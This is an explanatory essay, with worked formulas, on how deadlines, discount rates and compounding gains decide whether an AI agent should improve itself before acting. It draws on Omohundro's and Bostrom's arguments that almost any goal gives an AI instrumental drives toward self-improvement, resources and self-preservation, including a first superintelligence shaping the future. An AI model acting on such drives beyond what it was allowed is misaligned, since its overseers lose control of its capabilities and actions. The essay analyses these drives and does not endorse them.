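# How time horizon and discounting decide whether an AI should improve itself before acting

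## Improving first or acting now: the terms of the choice

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal. Some agents can also improve themselves by rewriting their code, building tools, gathering knowledge or adding computing power. This makes them better at pursuing the goal but leaves less time to do so. For example, a program that transcribes handwritten registers in a county archive might manage 10 pages an hour if it starts at once, or 30 pages an hour if it first spends 20 hours training on old handwriting. If the archive stays open for another 100 hours, starting at once yields 1,000 pages, while training first yields 2,400, all in the last 80 hours. If the archive closes in 24 hours, starting at once yields 240 pages and training first yields 120.

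The upgrade is equally good in both cases, but its value differs because the closing time does. A well-known argument about advanced AI largely leaves out this dependence. It holds that having almost any goal is enough to give an AI a tendency to improve itself.

### Why almost any goal seems to favour self-improvement

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) starts from the standard account of rational choice. The agent estimates the consequences of its possible actions and takes the one with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences, weighted by their probabilities. Changing its own software or hardware is one of those actions. Most actions produce a single result, whereas a better algorithm improves the results of everything the agent does afterwards. This applies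 to almost any goal, since a program that plays chess, proves theorems or earns money will do more of it if it uses its time, energy and memory more efficiently. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) based the argument on permanence: "Because they last forever, these kinds of self-changes can provide huge benefits".

The argument leans heavily on "forever". In the archive that closes in 24 hours, the upgrade lasts for four.

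Omohundro did leave room for a trade-off between improving and acting. He told the 2007 audience that because most resources are in space, a chess program would have reason to build a spaceship, especially if its time horizon is very long. In the same talk he proposed a "Resource Balance Principle", which he applied to organs, code, hardware and memory. A body has limited room for a heart and lungs, for example, and the best division is the one at which enlarging the heart slightly would help as much as enlarging the lungs slightly. Time is one of the four basic resources he names, so the principle ought to apply to time too. An agent should then keep improving itself only as long as another hour of improvement adds more to the final result than another hour of work.

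The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them because reaching them raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes cognitive enhancement, self-preservation, stable goals, better technology and more resources. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, which help an agent that makes paperclips as much as one that calculates the decimals of pi.

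Omohundro and Bostrom both write about what an AI would "want", and Omohundro calls the convergent tendencies "drives". Bostrom dislikes that word because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He notes that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return but no drive to do it. The legal scholar Peter Salib disagrees with them on the main question but agrees that such language need not be literal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) allows that an AI's reasons, fears and goals may be metaphors. His argument requires only that a system able to carry out complex plans for an objective will act as if it had them.

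### The price that Bostrom attached

Bostrom qualified his claim about cognitive enhancement. An agent might prefer less intelligence and knowledge, he wrote, if they take "time and effort" to acquire or require extra storage and processing. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may likewise have little need for intelligence of its own.

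Some improvements are hardly worth making even when they take few resources. An agent with inconsistent probability estimates is vulnerable to a clever bookmaker, who can offer it a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom replies that an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker has little reason to correct its estimates. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from the previous year, expects a self-improving system to look for every possible weakness, including those that nobody yet exploits, and to have an incentive to remove them all if that does not take too many resources. With this last condition, Omohundro concedes most of Bostrom's point, since how much an agent repairs depends on the resources the repair takes and how long the agent will benefit from it.

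The most direct discussion of time is in Bostrom's sixteenth footnote, which lists reasons why a singleton, his word for a superintelligent agent without serious rivals, might leave some technology undeveloped. One reason is that development would take too many resources for the benefit it would bring, for instance because the singleton has a very high discount rate, meaning that results lose value quickly the later they come. Such a rate "strongly discourages investment". The footnote is about technology and the sea squirt example is about cognition, but the two overlap. Bostrom's technologies include more efficient algorithms that would speed up a software agent's own mental functions, which would ordinarily be considered self-improvement.

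Bostrom argues in his next footnote that discounting does not set a date after which further expansion stops being worthwhile, even if an agent discounts future resources exponentially and the speed of light limits their growth to a polynomial rate. This is because discounting shrinks the present value of what a far-off expedition uses and what it gains by the same factor. The discount rate therefore penalises the delay between using resources and gaining them. In the archive example, this delay runs from the first hour of training until the program's extra pages make up for those it could have transcribed while training.

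Bostrom makes his strongest claim about cognitive enhancement for one special case. If an agent's goals are fairly unbounded, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and so shape the future as it prefers, it would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement. An upgrade would then improve an enormous amount of later work. The agent would also be under time pressure, because if it improves too slowly, another may become superintelligent first.

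### The quantities

Self-improvement is any step by which an agent raises its own later performance, whether through algorithms, tools, knowledge, training or computing power. Acting is working directly on the final goal with the ability the agent has now, which for the archive program means 10 pages an hour. The delay, *d*, is the time one improvement takes, here 20 hours. The gain factor, *m*, is the number by which the improvement multiplies output per unit of time, here 3. The opportunity cost is what the agent would have achieved by acting during the delay, here 20 hours at 10 pages an hour, or 200 pages. This cost depends on present ability as well as time, so a program that worked at one page an hour would give up only 20 pages for the same training.

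A deadline is a moment after which nothing counts for the agent, and *T* is the time remaining before it. In the first version of the case, *T* is 100 hours.

Discounting gradually reduces the value of later results. With a discount rate *r* of 1% an hour, a page that the program finishes 20 hours from now counts for *e*^(−0.01 × 20), or about 0.82, of a page finished now. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards, usually counts time in steps and multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of waiting. With one-hour steps, a γ of 0.99 also gives about 0.82 after 20 hours.

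Designers may discount future rewards for reasons other than impatience. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical work on ideal agents, γ can stand for the probability that the agent survives each step. Often the reason is mathematical convenience. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a γ below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite for a task that never ends, provided the rewards are bounded. A designer may therefore make an agent short-sighted without intending to decide anything about self-improvement.

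The effective horizon is roughly how far ahead results still matter to a discounting agent, about 1/*r* or 1/(1−γ). At a discount rate of 1% an hour, it is 100 hours. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so an endless future discounted at γ = 0.99 has the same total weight as 100 undiscounted steps. Results beyond the effective horizon still count, since the first 100 steps take in only about 63% of the total weight at γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that takes in all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, this is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up, so at γ = 0.99 it takes 299 steps to reach 95%. The same framework covers deadlines by setting every weight after some step to zero.

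METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a running set of measurements called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in human experts' working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. This is unrelated to how far ahead the model cares about results.

A longer effective horizon does not always favour the option with the later reward. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one choice yields 10 at once and the other yields 0, then 50, then −50. The second choice is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. The paper also mentions a single switch at 0.5, but its formula does not support this. A very impatient agent gives the 50 too little weight, and a very patient one counts the later loss almost in full. Upgrades can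 also bring a gain followed by a loss. Omohundro warns that a modification that subtly altered an agent's goals would make it behave badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. A patient agent therefore has more at stake in any upgrade, good or bad, which is why he expects such systems to deliberate carefully before they change themselves.

### Three kinds of improvement

The training in the archive example is a single upgrade, which the agent decides on once. It delays the work, then the program runs at its new, faster speed until the end.

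Other upgrades compound, because the improved agent is also better at improving. Omohundro quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. The improvement rate, *g*, is the proportional growth in ability per unit of time while the agent works on itself. At 5.5% an hour, the program triples its speed in 20 hours, as before, but another 20 hours triple it again, to 90 pages an hour. With 100 hours available, two rounds yield 5,400 pages, compared with 2,400 for one. The agent faces the decision again after every round. The second round adds 60 pages an hour to the program's speed where the first added 20, but the agent forgoes 600 pages of work during it, compared with 200 during the first.

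An agent can also learn from the job without pausing. Omohundro's account of the rational agent already includes this, since the agent acts, observes the result, and corrects its beliefs. Suppose the program's speed rises steadily from 10 to 12 pages an hour over its first 20 hours because it has seen more handwriting. It will have transcribed about 220 pages in that time. The agent gives up no output to improve, so it doesn't have to choose between improving first and acting now, unless it can pick work that teaches more and produces less, such as starting with the hardest registers. However, this kind of experience mostly improves the agent at what it is already doing.

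### Three kinds of goal

The calculation so far applies when output accumulates, so that each additional page adds value. Omohundro's chess player, whose utility is the total number of games it wins, has this kind of goal, and so does Bostrom's AI that calculates pi. For such goals, an upgrade is worth the extra output it produces in the remaining time, minus the output lost to the delay.

A second type of goal is a single job that counts only when it is finished. Suppose the program must transcribe a register of 250 pages. Starting at once takes 25 hours. Improving first takes just over 28 hours, 20 for training and a little over 8 for transcription. If the archive closes in 26 hours, the program that trained first ends with 180 pages and has achieved nothing. With a register of 600 pages and a later closing time, training first is faster, taking 40 hours instead of 60. The size of the job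 now decides whether to train first, as remaining time did for accumulating output. The sea squirt larva is an extreme case, because it has only one rock to find and its equipment for finding rocks is a burden afterward.

Even an agent with a small, finite job may have a lasting reason to improve. Bostrom gives an example, though he offers it as an argument about resources. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the last, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. The same reasoning would extend to improving its instruments and judgement, to gain certainty rather than speed. Bostrom states that the argument assumes the extra effort has no relevant downside for the agent. Even a slight downside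 to each check would eventually end the checking, because the benefit of the next one keeps shrinking.

The third type is a job beyond the agent's present ability. If the register is in a script the program cannot read, the program's present output is zero, so it gives up no output by training. The gain factor is undefined, since no multiple of zero gives 30 pages an hour. The program can reach the goal only by improving first, and only if the delay fits into the time available. Often ability is a matter of degree. An agent with a 5% chance of success now and a 60% chance after an upgrade gives up very little by waiting, provided it gets only one attempt and the job will still be there.

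The opportunity cost returns when the agent has other work to do. If its goal covers all the registers in the archive, including many it can already read, every hour spent on the unknown script means 10 fewer pages read from the others. An agent with a short effective horizon may then never learn the script, however much the registers written in it would add in the long run. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* makes the general point that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

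## How a fixed deadline decides the choice

The archive program should start transcribing at once if it has 24 hours left, but train first if it has 100. The two plans do equally well at some deadline in between, which can be found with simple algebra. This assumes that the agent knows the deadline and that a result counts in full whenever it arrives before then.

### The break-even point for one upgrade

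Measure output in days of work at the agent's present speed. An agent that acts for all of the remaining time produces *T*. An agent that first spends *d* on an upgrade has *T* − *d* left and works *m* times as fast, so it produces *m*(*T* − *d*). Improving first is better when *m*(*T* − *d*) > *T*, which rearranges to

*T* > *dm*/(*m* − 1).

For the archive program, with a delay of 20 hours and a gain factor of 3, the break-even point is 30 hours. If the archive closes in 30 hours, the program transcribes 300 pages whether or not it improves itself first.

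The right-hand side equals *d* + *d*/(*m* − 1). The first term is the delay itself, and the second is the time the improved agent needs to make up the work it missed. The trained program processes 20 more pages an hour than before, so it recovers the 200 lost pages in 10 hours. An upgrade that takes 10 days and raises output by 25% is worthwhile only if the deadline is more than 50 days away, because the agent recovers a quarter of a day's work each day. A one-day upgrade that raises output by 1% needs a deadline more than 101 days away. If training made the archive program ten times as fast, its threshold would fall to about 22 hours, and no gain could bring it below the 20 hours that training takes.

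The agent's present ability does not appear in the formula. A fast program gives up more output than a slow one while it trains, but it gains proportionally more afterward, so both have the same threshold. This is true only of upgrades that multiply output. If a tool instead adds a fixed 20 pages an hour and takes 20 hours to build, a faster program needs a longer deadline to justify building it. A program that produces 10 pages an hour needs more than 30 hours in total. One that produces 60 needs more than 80, because it gives up 1,200 pages during the building and still gains only 20 an hour.

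Operators of AI services face the same tradeoff. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026) notes that for online coding agents, lasting demand can justify the effort of building a reusable tool, but the tool may go unused if demand is short-lived.

### Upgrades that build on one another

Most agents that can improve once can do so again. *Toy problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents this situation as a puzzle in which an agent has *N* days to produce as much as possible. Each day, it either raises its production capacity or uses the capacity it has.

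In one version of the puzzle, the agent starts with no capacity and gains one unit for each day it spends improving. If it improves for *s* days and then produces for the remaining *N* − *s*, its total output is *s*(*N* − *s*). That product is largest when *s* = *N*/2, so the agent should spend half its time improving, however long the deadline is.

In the other version the agent starts with a capacity of 1, and each day of improvement multiplies it by a factor *F*. The total is then *F*^*s* × (*N* − *s*). Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives *s* = *N* − 1/ln *F*, so the agent should improve for that many days, or not at all if the number is negative. For *F* = 1.1, a gain of 10% a day, 1/ln *F* is about 10.5.

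With 10 days, the formula gives an improvement time of −0.5 days, so the agent should act from the first day. It produces 10 units, compared with 9.9 if it spends one day improving. With 100 days, it should improve for about 89.5 days and act for the remaining 10.5. It then produces roughly 53,000 units, compared with 100 if it never improves.

| Days available | Days improving, gains that add | Days improving, gains of 10% a day that compound | Share of time improving, compounding |
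|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | 9.5 | 48% |
| 50 | 25 | 39.5 | 79% |
| 100 | 50 | 89.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 989.5 | 99% |

When gains compound, the agent spends at most 10.5 days acting, and any time the deadline allows beyond that goes to improvement. A longer deadline makes the agent far more productive in the end, but the agent also goes longer without producing anything.

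*Toy problem* concludes that in most scenarios the agent should spend 80–90% of its time on improvement, but the post's own formula does not support this. The share is 1 − 1/(*N* ln *F*), which lies between 80% and 90% only when the deadline is five to ten times 1/ln *F*, or about 52 to 105 days at a gain of 10% a day. Shorter deadlines give smaller shares, down to zero, and longer ones push the share towards 100%. The share is zero in the post's example of a 1% daily gain over 100 days, and always 50% in the post's additive version. The post also correctly concludes that the more time the agent has, the smaller the daily gain that makes improvement worthwhile.

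Real upgrades come in blocks, and here the agent can reapply the single-upgrade threshold after each one. The archive program triples its speed with every 20 hours of training, so another round increases its total output as long as more than 30 hours remain. With 100 hours available, it should train for four rounds, then transcribe 16,200 pages in the remaining 20 hours at 810 pages an hour. Stopping after two rounds would yield 5,400 pages, and a fifth round would leave no time to transcribe.

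### Why the best plan switches once

The same reasoning gives a rule for improvement that proceeds continuously. Suppose that an agent with remaining time *T* considers improving for one more hour. Its ability rises by the proportion *g*, and it keeps that gain for the time it has left, so the hour adds about *g* × *T* hours' worth of present output. The price is one hour's worth. The agent should therefore go on improving while

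*g* × *T* > 1,

where *T* counts down as the deadline approaches. With a constant improvement rate, the agent switches to acting when the remaining time has fallen to 1/*g*. In the compounding puzzle, ln *F* is the improvement rate, about 9.5% a day, which is where the 10.5 days come from.

If the deadline is certain, an agent should do all its improvement before it acts. It can't do better by alternating between the two to have some early output as insurance. If a plan has a spell of acting just before a spell of improvement, the agent can swap them. It finishes both with the same ability and at the same time as before, so the rest of the plan doesn't change, but it produces more because it acts with greater ability. Repeating the swap moves all the improvement to the front. A reply to *Toy problem* likens this result to what control theorists call a bang-bang solution, in which the best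 setting of a control is at one extreme and then at the other.

Another objection is that raising capacity usually costs money, so the agent has to use its capacity to pay for the increase. The swap argument still works in this case. *Cookie Clicker* (Demaine, Ito and colleagues, 2018) analyses an online game of the same name in which the player accumulates cookies and spends them on items that bake more cookies per second. Suppose a player's next move is to buy an item, but the player waits *t* seconds after having enough cookies to buy it. Buying at once would give the player the same item plus the extra cookies it baked during those *t* seconds. So the best player buys each item as early as possible and at some point stops buying for good. The paper calls these two parts the Buying Phase and the Waiting Phase.

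An economic precursor of the rule is the theory of schooling in Ben-Porath's *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (1967). In that theory, a person who can learn at constant cost studies full time and then works full time, switching 1/*g* before retirement if the interest rate is zero. The sharp switch depends on the constant cost. If the eighth hour of study in a day teaches less than the first, a person does better to mix study with work and study less as retirement approaches. Ben-Porath thought this much closer to real working lives, and it probably describes many artificial agents better too, since each day's easiest improvements will soon run out.

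With a constant *g*, the agent can miss the best moment to start acting by a wide margin and still produce most of the maximum. An agent that starts when only half the ideal time is left produces 82% of the maximum, and one that starts with twice the ideal time left produces 74%. Misjudging the deadline can be much worse. If the deadline falls 1/*g* earlier than the agent believed, it arrives just as the agent is about to start acting, and the agent produces nothing. If the deadline moved later as fast as time passed, *T* would never shrink, and the agent would never start acting.

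### When improvement slows down

An improvement rate rarely stays constant, and if it falls, the best time to switch from improving to acting comes earlier. As *g* shrinks, 1/*g* grows, so the agent needs more remaining time to make another improvement step worthwhile, even as the deadline gets closer.

An agent has 100 days and an initial improvement rate, *g*, of 10% a day. If the rate holds, the agent should improve for 90 days and act for 10, producing about 81,000 days' worth of its original output. If each day of improvement instead adds only a tenth of its *original* ability, the rate falls to 5% when ability has doubled and to 2% when it has grown fivefold. The agent should then switch to acting after 45 days, and it produces about 300 days' worth. If the rate halves every week, the agent should switch after about 21 days, and it produces about 190 days' worth. An agent that acts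 throughout produces 100 days' worth. The improvement rate starts at 10% in all three improvement cases, so an early measurement of *g* gives little indication of how long improvement will remain worthwhile.

People have long disputed whether *g* would fall, hold or rise in an AI that works on itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out three positions on the returns from reinvesting cognitive gains. The pessimistic position is that easy discoveries run out and each further linear gain takes exponentially more computing power, so the gains from successive rounds of reinvestment soon dwindle to almost nothing. The middle position is modelled on the world economy, where reinvestment has kept growth roughly exponential for decades. The third is that returns are much stronger, because an AI can reinvest in larger and faster hardware and better basic algorithms,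 while people have been unable to make any of these changes to their own brains. An agent with a distant deadline would improve itself only for a while before starting work if returns dwindle, but would spend nearly all its time improving if they stay constant or grow.

The rule can also fail when returns rise, because the test *g* × *T* > 1 compares acting with only the next small step of improvement and leaves out anything that step might make possible. Suppose an agent has 40 days, the first 10 days of work on itself add nothing, and after that its ability grows by 20% a day. On the first day *g* is zero, so by the test the agent should act at once, which yields 40 days' worth of output. If it does the groundwork, improves for 25 more days and acts for the last 5, it produces about 740 days' worth. When the improvement rate only ever falls, a step that fails the test today will also fail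 tomorrow, so the agent can safely stop checking. When the rate may rise, the agent has to compare whole plans. Demaine and colleagues could rely on the one-step test for their game because each purchase raises the player's present rate and the price of the next item never falls, so further purchases become less attractive.

### Learning on the job

The calculation so far credits acting with no effect on ability, though many agents get better by working. Let ability grow at the rate *q* while the agent acts and at the faster rate *g* while it improves itself. If the agent acts for the whole remaining time, its output grows as it goes and comes to (*e*^(*qT*) − 1)/*q* in units of present output. A short extra spell of improvement raises that total by the proportion *g*, but it also removes the last and most productive moment of acting, when the agent would have been working at *e*^(*qT*) times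 its present speed. Improvement pays while its gain is larger than that loss:

*g* > *q*/(1 − *e*^(−*qT*)).

As *q* approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches 1/*T*, which gives the earlier rule. As *T* grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to *q*, so even an agent with unlimited time has no reason to stop and improve unless doing so raises its ability faster than working on the job would.

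A modest amount of learning on the job barely changes the plan. At *g* = 10% a day, an agent that learns nothing while acting switches from improving itself to acting with 10 days left. If acting raises its ability by 2% a day, it switches with about 11 days left, and at 5% with about 14. The effect then grows quickly. At 8% the agent switches with 20 days left, and at 10% it never sets time aside to improve. The choice depends on how much faster the agent improves by setting time aside than by practice, so an agent that considered only its improvement rate would overrate its upgrades.

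An agent can often choose between tasks that teach it more or less. Ben-Porath observed that time on the job cannot sensibly be divided into pure work and pure learning, and that people choose between activities with different mixes of the two. The archive program could have three such options. It could train, which produces nothing and raises its ability by 10% a day; transcribe difficult registers, at half the output and 6% a day; or transcribe easy ones, at full output with nothing learned. The best plan is to train until about 12 days before the deadline, transcribe difficult registers for nearly four days, and transcribe easy ones for the last eight. The program still learns first, but it starts useful work two days earlier than if it could only train or transcribe easy registers.

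### One job that counts only when finished

When the goal is a single job, what counts is how long it would take at the agent's present speed. Call that time *J*. With a single upgrade the agent finishes after *d* + *J*/*m*, which is sooner than *J* if

*J* > *dm*/(*m* − 1).

The threshold is the same as before, which is 30 hours for the archive program. At its present speed, the program would take less time than that on the 250-page register (25 hours) and more on the 600-page one (60 hours).

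If an agent's speed grows continuously at a rate *g*, and a job would take a time *J* at its starting speed, then an agent that improves for a time *s* before doing the job finishes after *s* + *J* × *e*^(−*gs*). To finish soonest, the agent should improve until the job would take 1/*g* and then do it. At an improvement rate of 10% a day, a 50-day job calls for about 16 days of improvement and 10 of work, 26 days in all. If the job would take less than 10 days at the starting speed, the agent should start immediately.

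The deadline now determines only whether the job can be done at all. If it is less than 26 days away, no plan succeeds. If it is 30 days away, the agent will be late if it starts work immediately, but will finish in time if it first spends anywhere from roughly 8 to 26 days improving itself. If it is 50 or more days away, the agent can finish in time without improving, and has a reason to improve only if it values finishing early. An agent with a single modest job and a generous deadline is therefore among the least likely to need an upgrade.

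In the game Cookie Clicker, a player who wants to reach *M* cookies as soon as possible, and who now bakes *G* per second, should buy an item that costs *y* cookies and adds *x* per second only if *M*/*y* is at least 1 + *G*/*x*. Here *M*/*G* is the length of the job at the present speed, *y*/*G* is the delay, and (*G* + *x*)/*G* is the gain factor, so this condition is the same as the threshold above.

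The game also shows that rising prices end the improving stage early, just as a falling *g* does. Take an item that adds as much as the player's starting rate, and a target of 1,000 times the item's first price. If the price never changes, the player should buy the item 999 times before waiting for the cookies to accumulate. In the real game, each purchase raises the price by 15%, and the player should buy it only 26 times. Demaine and colleagues also give a quick approximation, which yields 49 here because it drops a term that they expect to be small.

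An agent with several upgrades on offer also has to choose their order. When a player can buy either a cheap item or an expensive one that adds more per cookie spent, the cheap item comes first while the player's rate is low, because saving up for the expensive one would take too long. For an item that costs 10 cookies and adds 1 cookie a second, and another that costs 100 and adds 20, the expensive one comes first once the rate passes 18 cookies a second. Some versions of the general problem, with many items and rising prices, are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. But simply making the most attractive purchase each time comes close to the best result when the target is large, so an agent may lose little by planning its upgrades roughly.

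### Waiting for faster computers

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues studied a slightly different form of the single-job problem, in which a research group has a fixed budget and a long calculation to run. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Money spent on today's machine cannot buy a better one next year, so the group must decide whether to begin now or wait.

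If the calculation would take *J* months on a present machine, the group will finish after *s* + *J* × 2^(−*s*/18) months if it waits *s* months before starting. This is the single-job formula with an improvement rate *g* of ln 2/18, or about 3.9% a month, so the threshold 1/*g* is about 26 months. The group should start any shorter calculation immediately. For a longer one, it should wait until machines are fast enough to finish in 26 months. Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a 41.2-month calculation. The group waits for a year, computes for 26 months, and finishes 3.25 months sooner than if it had started at once.

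The saving is modest, and it depends on the growth continuing. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation with almost the same constant, 2.17 years, and adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If it failed six months into the group's year of waiting, and the group noticed and bought its machine then, it would still finish in under 39 months. If the group waited the full year anyway, it would need almost 45 months, several more than if it had never waited.

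These astronomers have an easier choice in one respect than an agent that improves itself, because other people build the faster machines. The group gives up only an early start on this one calculation and can spend the year on something else or, as Gottbrath and colleagues suggest, at the beach. An agent that has to produce its own improvements spends its working time on them, so any other goals it has must also wait.

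Developers of AI models face a version of the question with a deadline instead of a fixed job. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) at the research organisation Epoch AI asked when a developer should start training a model that must be ready by a given date. Starting later means better hardware but less time to use it. The amount of computation is the hardware's efficiency at the start multiplied by the time left, the same product as in the compounding puzzle, so the best run again lasts 1/*g*. A longer run would achieve less than one started later with better hardware or algorithms. They put the yearly improvement in hardware at 28%, which gives 3.55 years, and adding improvements in algorithms shortens this to 1.22 years. Epoch AI has since revised the second figure to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, because it now estimates that progress in algorithms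 alone cuts the computation needed by two-thirds each year.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, another LessWrong post, checked the theory against 95 past training runs. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded only the tightest of the proposed limits. But developers did not seem to have timed their runs by the formula. Their chips were 2.54 years old on average, and there was no sign of a trade-off between the length of a run and the efficiency of its hardware. One likely reason is that new chips arrive every year or two, while most runs are much shorter, so a brief wait usually brings nothing better. Another is that a developer can reuse its chips after the run, which makes buying them late less costly than the model assumes. Epoch AI replied by defending the limit as an upper bound, but conceded that developers mostly weigh the gains from more training against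 the disadvantages of a late release. The bound may well be right, but the fact that runs have stayed within it is weak support for the reasoning behind it, since many other explanations would also predict runs of a few months. The least realistic part of these formulas is the assumption that improvement is smooth. Where progress comes in jumps, the single-upgrade threshold is the better guide, with *d* as the time until the next jump.

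### A job beyond present ability

When the agent can't yet do a job, like the register in an unknown script, it has to improve first. The rate-goal version of Cookie Clicker, in which the player must reach a certain baking rate as soon as possible, shows this case on its own. The player buys whenever possible until the rate is high enough, with no Waiting Phase.

Once the agent reaches the required level, the single-job rule applies again. Suppose a job needs four times the agent's present ability and the agent improves by 10% a day. It reaches the required level after about 14 days. If the job would then take 5 days, the agent should begin, because 5 days is less than 1/*g*, which is 10 days. If the job would take 30 days at that level, the agent should improve for another 11 days and then do the work in 10.

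The agent needs just under 19 days in all to improve itself and do the 5-day job. That effort is worthwhile if the deadline is 19 days away, but if it is 18 days away, the agent might as well not start. If the agent has other work that won't benefit from what it learns, the hard job must also be worth more than the 19 days of ordinary output it displaces.

Often the job is possible but unlikely to succeed, and then the number of attempts matters. An agent that has one attempt, which others will not take from it, should keep improving until there is just enough time left to make the attempt. It should therefore improve for longer than an agent with an accumulating goal and the same deadline, unless the attempt takes longer than 1/*g*. If an agent can try repeatedly, and its chance of success in any short period is proportional to its ability, then its chance of succeeding at least once depends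 only on the ability it applies to the job, added up over the time it spends trying. That sum behaves like accumulated output, so the agent should stop improving and start trying when the remaining time falls to 1/*g*.

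## How discounting and the risk of being stopped decide it

If the archive never closes and the program counts every page equally, it should accept any upgrade that makes it faster, however long the training takes, because it loses a limited number of pages and keeps gaining pages forever. Discounting restores the trade-off, because the pages lost during training come first and so count for more than the pages gained later.

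### One upgrade without a deadline

Take an agent that acts from the start and never stops. It produces one unit of output an hour, and over an endless future the discount weights *e*^(−*rt*) add up to 1/*r*. An agent that first spends *d* on an upgrade produces *m* units an hour but gets to everything *d* later, so its total is *m* × *e*^(−*rd*)/*r*. Improving first is better when *m* × *e*^(−*rd*) exceeds 1, which rearranges to

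*d* < ln(*m*)/*r*.

At a discount rate of 1% an hour, the archive program should accept up to 110 hours of training to triple its speed, and the training takes only 20. It should start work at once only if its discount rate is above 5.5% an hour. An upgrade that takes 10 days and raises output by 25% is worthwhile only if the discount rate is below about 2.2% a day, which means an effective horizon of more than about 45 days.

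With a deadline and no discounting, that 25% upgrade was worthwhile only if more than 50 days remained, so for small gains an effective horizon works much like a deadline. The two differ for large gains. No gain can justify training that lasts until the deadline, but a discounting agent always has some future left, so a big enough gain can make up for any delay. If training made the program 1,000 times as fast, it should train for 20 hours even with an effective horizon of 3 hours. But because the formula uses the logarithm of the gain, justifying twice the delay requires the square of the gain.

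The agent's present speed again doesn't affect the decision, provided the upgrade multiplies output. The tool that takes 20 hours to build and adds a fixed 20 pages an hour still suits a slow program better. A program that reads 10 pages an hour should build it at any discount rate up to 5.5% an hour, while one that reads 60 should build it only at rates up to 1.4%.

The delay includes the time an agent needs to check that an upgrade works, which may be most of it. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) reports a chess programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games, about a day on a home computer, to show that one chess engine is 1% better than another. If that means 1% more output, a day of testing is worthwhile only when *r* is below 1% a day. Even this is optimistic, because in 10,000 games without draws, 5,050 wins is only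 one standard deviation above an even score, and luck alone would produce a result that good about one time in six. Reaching two standard deviations takes four times as many games, so *r* must be below 0.25% a day. Turchin also expects testing to take longer as a system grows more complex, so *d* would rise from one upgrade to the next.

When there is a closing time as well, both totals lose whatever would have come after it. Improving first is then better if

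*T* > (1/*r*) × ln[(*m* − 1)/(*m* × *e*^(−*rd*) − 1)].

Without discounting, the archive program should improve itself first only if it has more than 30 hours before closing time. That threshold rises to about 32 hours at a discount rate of 1% an hour and about 44 at 4%. At 5.5%, improving first is the worse choice however late the closing time is.

### The discount rate as a hurdle

When upgrades compound at rate *g*, an agent that improves itself for a time *s* multiplies its ability by *e*^(*gs*). Discounting at rate *r* shrinks the value of its later work by *e*^(−*rs*), so the whole plan is worth *e*^((*g*−*r*)*s*)/*r*. If *g* is below *r*, every day of improvement lowers this value, and the agent should act at once. If *g* is above *r*, every day of improvement raises it, and if *g* stays above *r* forever, the agent never has a reason to start acting. A company may apply the same test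 when it refuses any project that returns less than its cost of borrowing.

If the improvement rate *g* falls over time, the agent should stop improving on the day *g* drops to the discount rate *r*. Suppose an agent starts out improving by 10% a day and discounts at 5% a day. If each day of improvement adds a tenth of its original ability, it should improve for 10 days, until its ability has doubled. If its improvement rate halves every week, it should improve for 7 days. With a deadline 100 days away and no discounting, it should improve for 45 days in the first case and 21 in the second.

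Learning on the job raises the threshold under a deadline, but it does not change this hurdle as long as the agent learns more slowly than it discounts. This is because learning raises the value of all the agent's later work by the same proportion whether the agent starts today or next month.

To combine discounting with a deadline, consider an agent with *T* left that might spend one more hour on itself. Acting throughout is worth (1 − *e*^(−*rT*))/*r*. The extra hour raises that total by the proportion *g* and costs the agent its first hour of output, which counts in full. It should therefore go on improving while

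*g* > *r*/(1 − *e*^(−*rT*)).

As *r* approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches 1/*T*, the rule for a deadline alone. As *T* grows without limit, the right-hand side approaches *r*, the hurdle. An agent with *g* = 10% a day and *r* = 5% a day should switch to acting with about 14 days left, compared with 10 days if it did not discount. At *r* = 8% it should switch with about 20 days left, and at 10% or more it should never improve itself.

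These are the same numbers as for an agent that does not discount but learns on the job at 5%, 8% or 10% a day. In both cases, an hour of improvement takes away the agent's most valuable hour of acting, which is the last one if it learns on the job and the first one if it discounts.

With 100 days available, the agent that discounts at 5% improves for about 86 days, only four fewer than it would without discounting. Its output is then worth 742 days of present work, compared with 20 if it acts throughout.

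### Valuing a software developer as an asset

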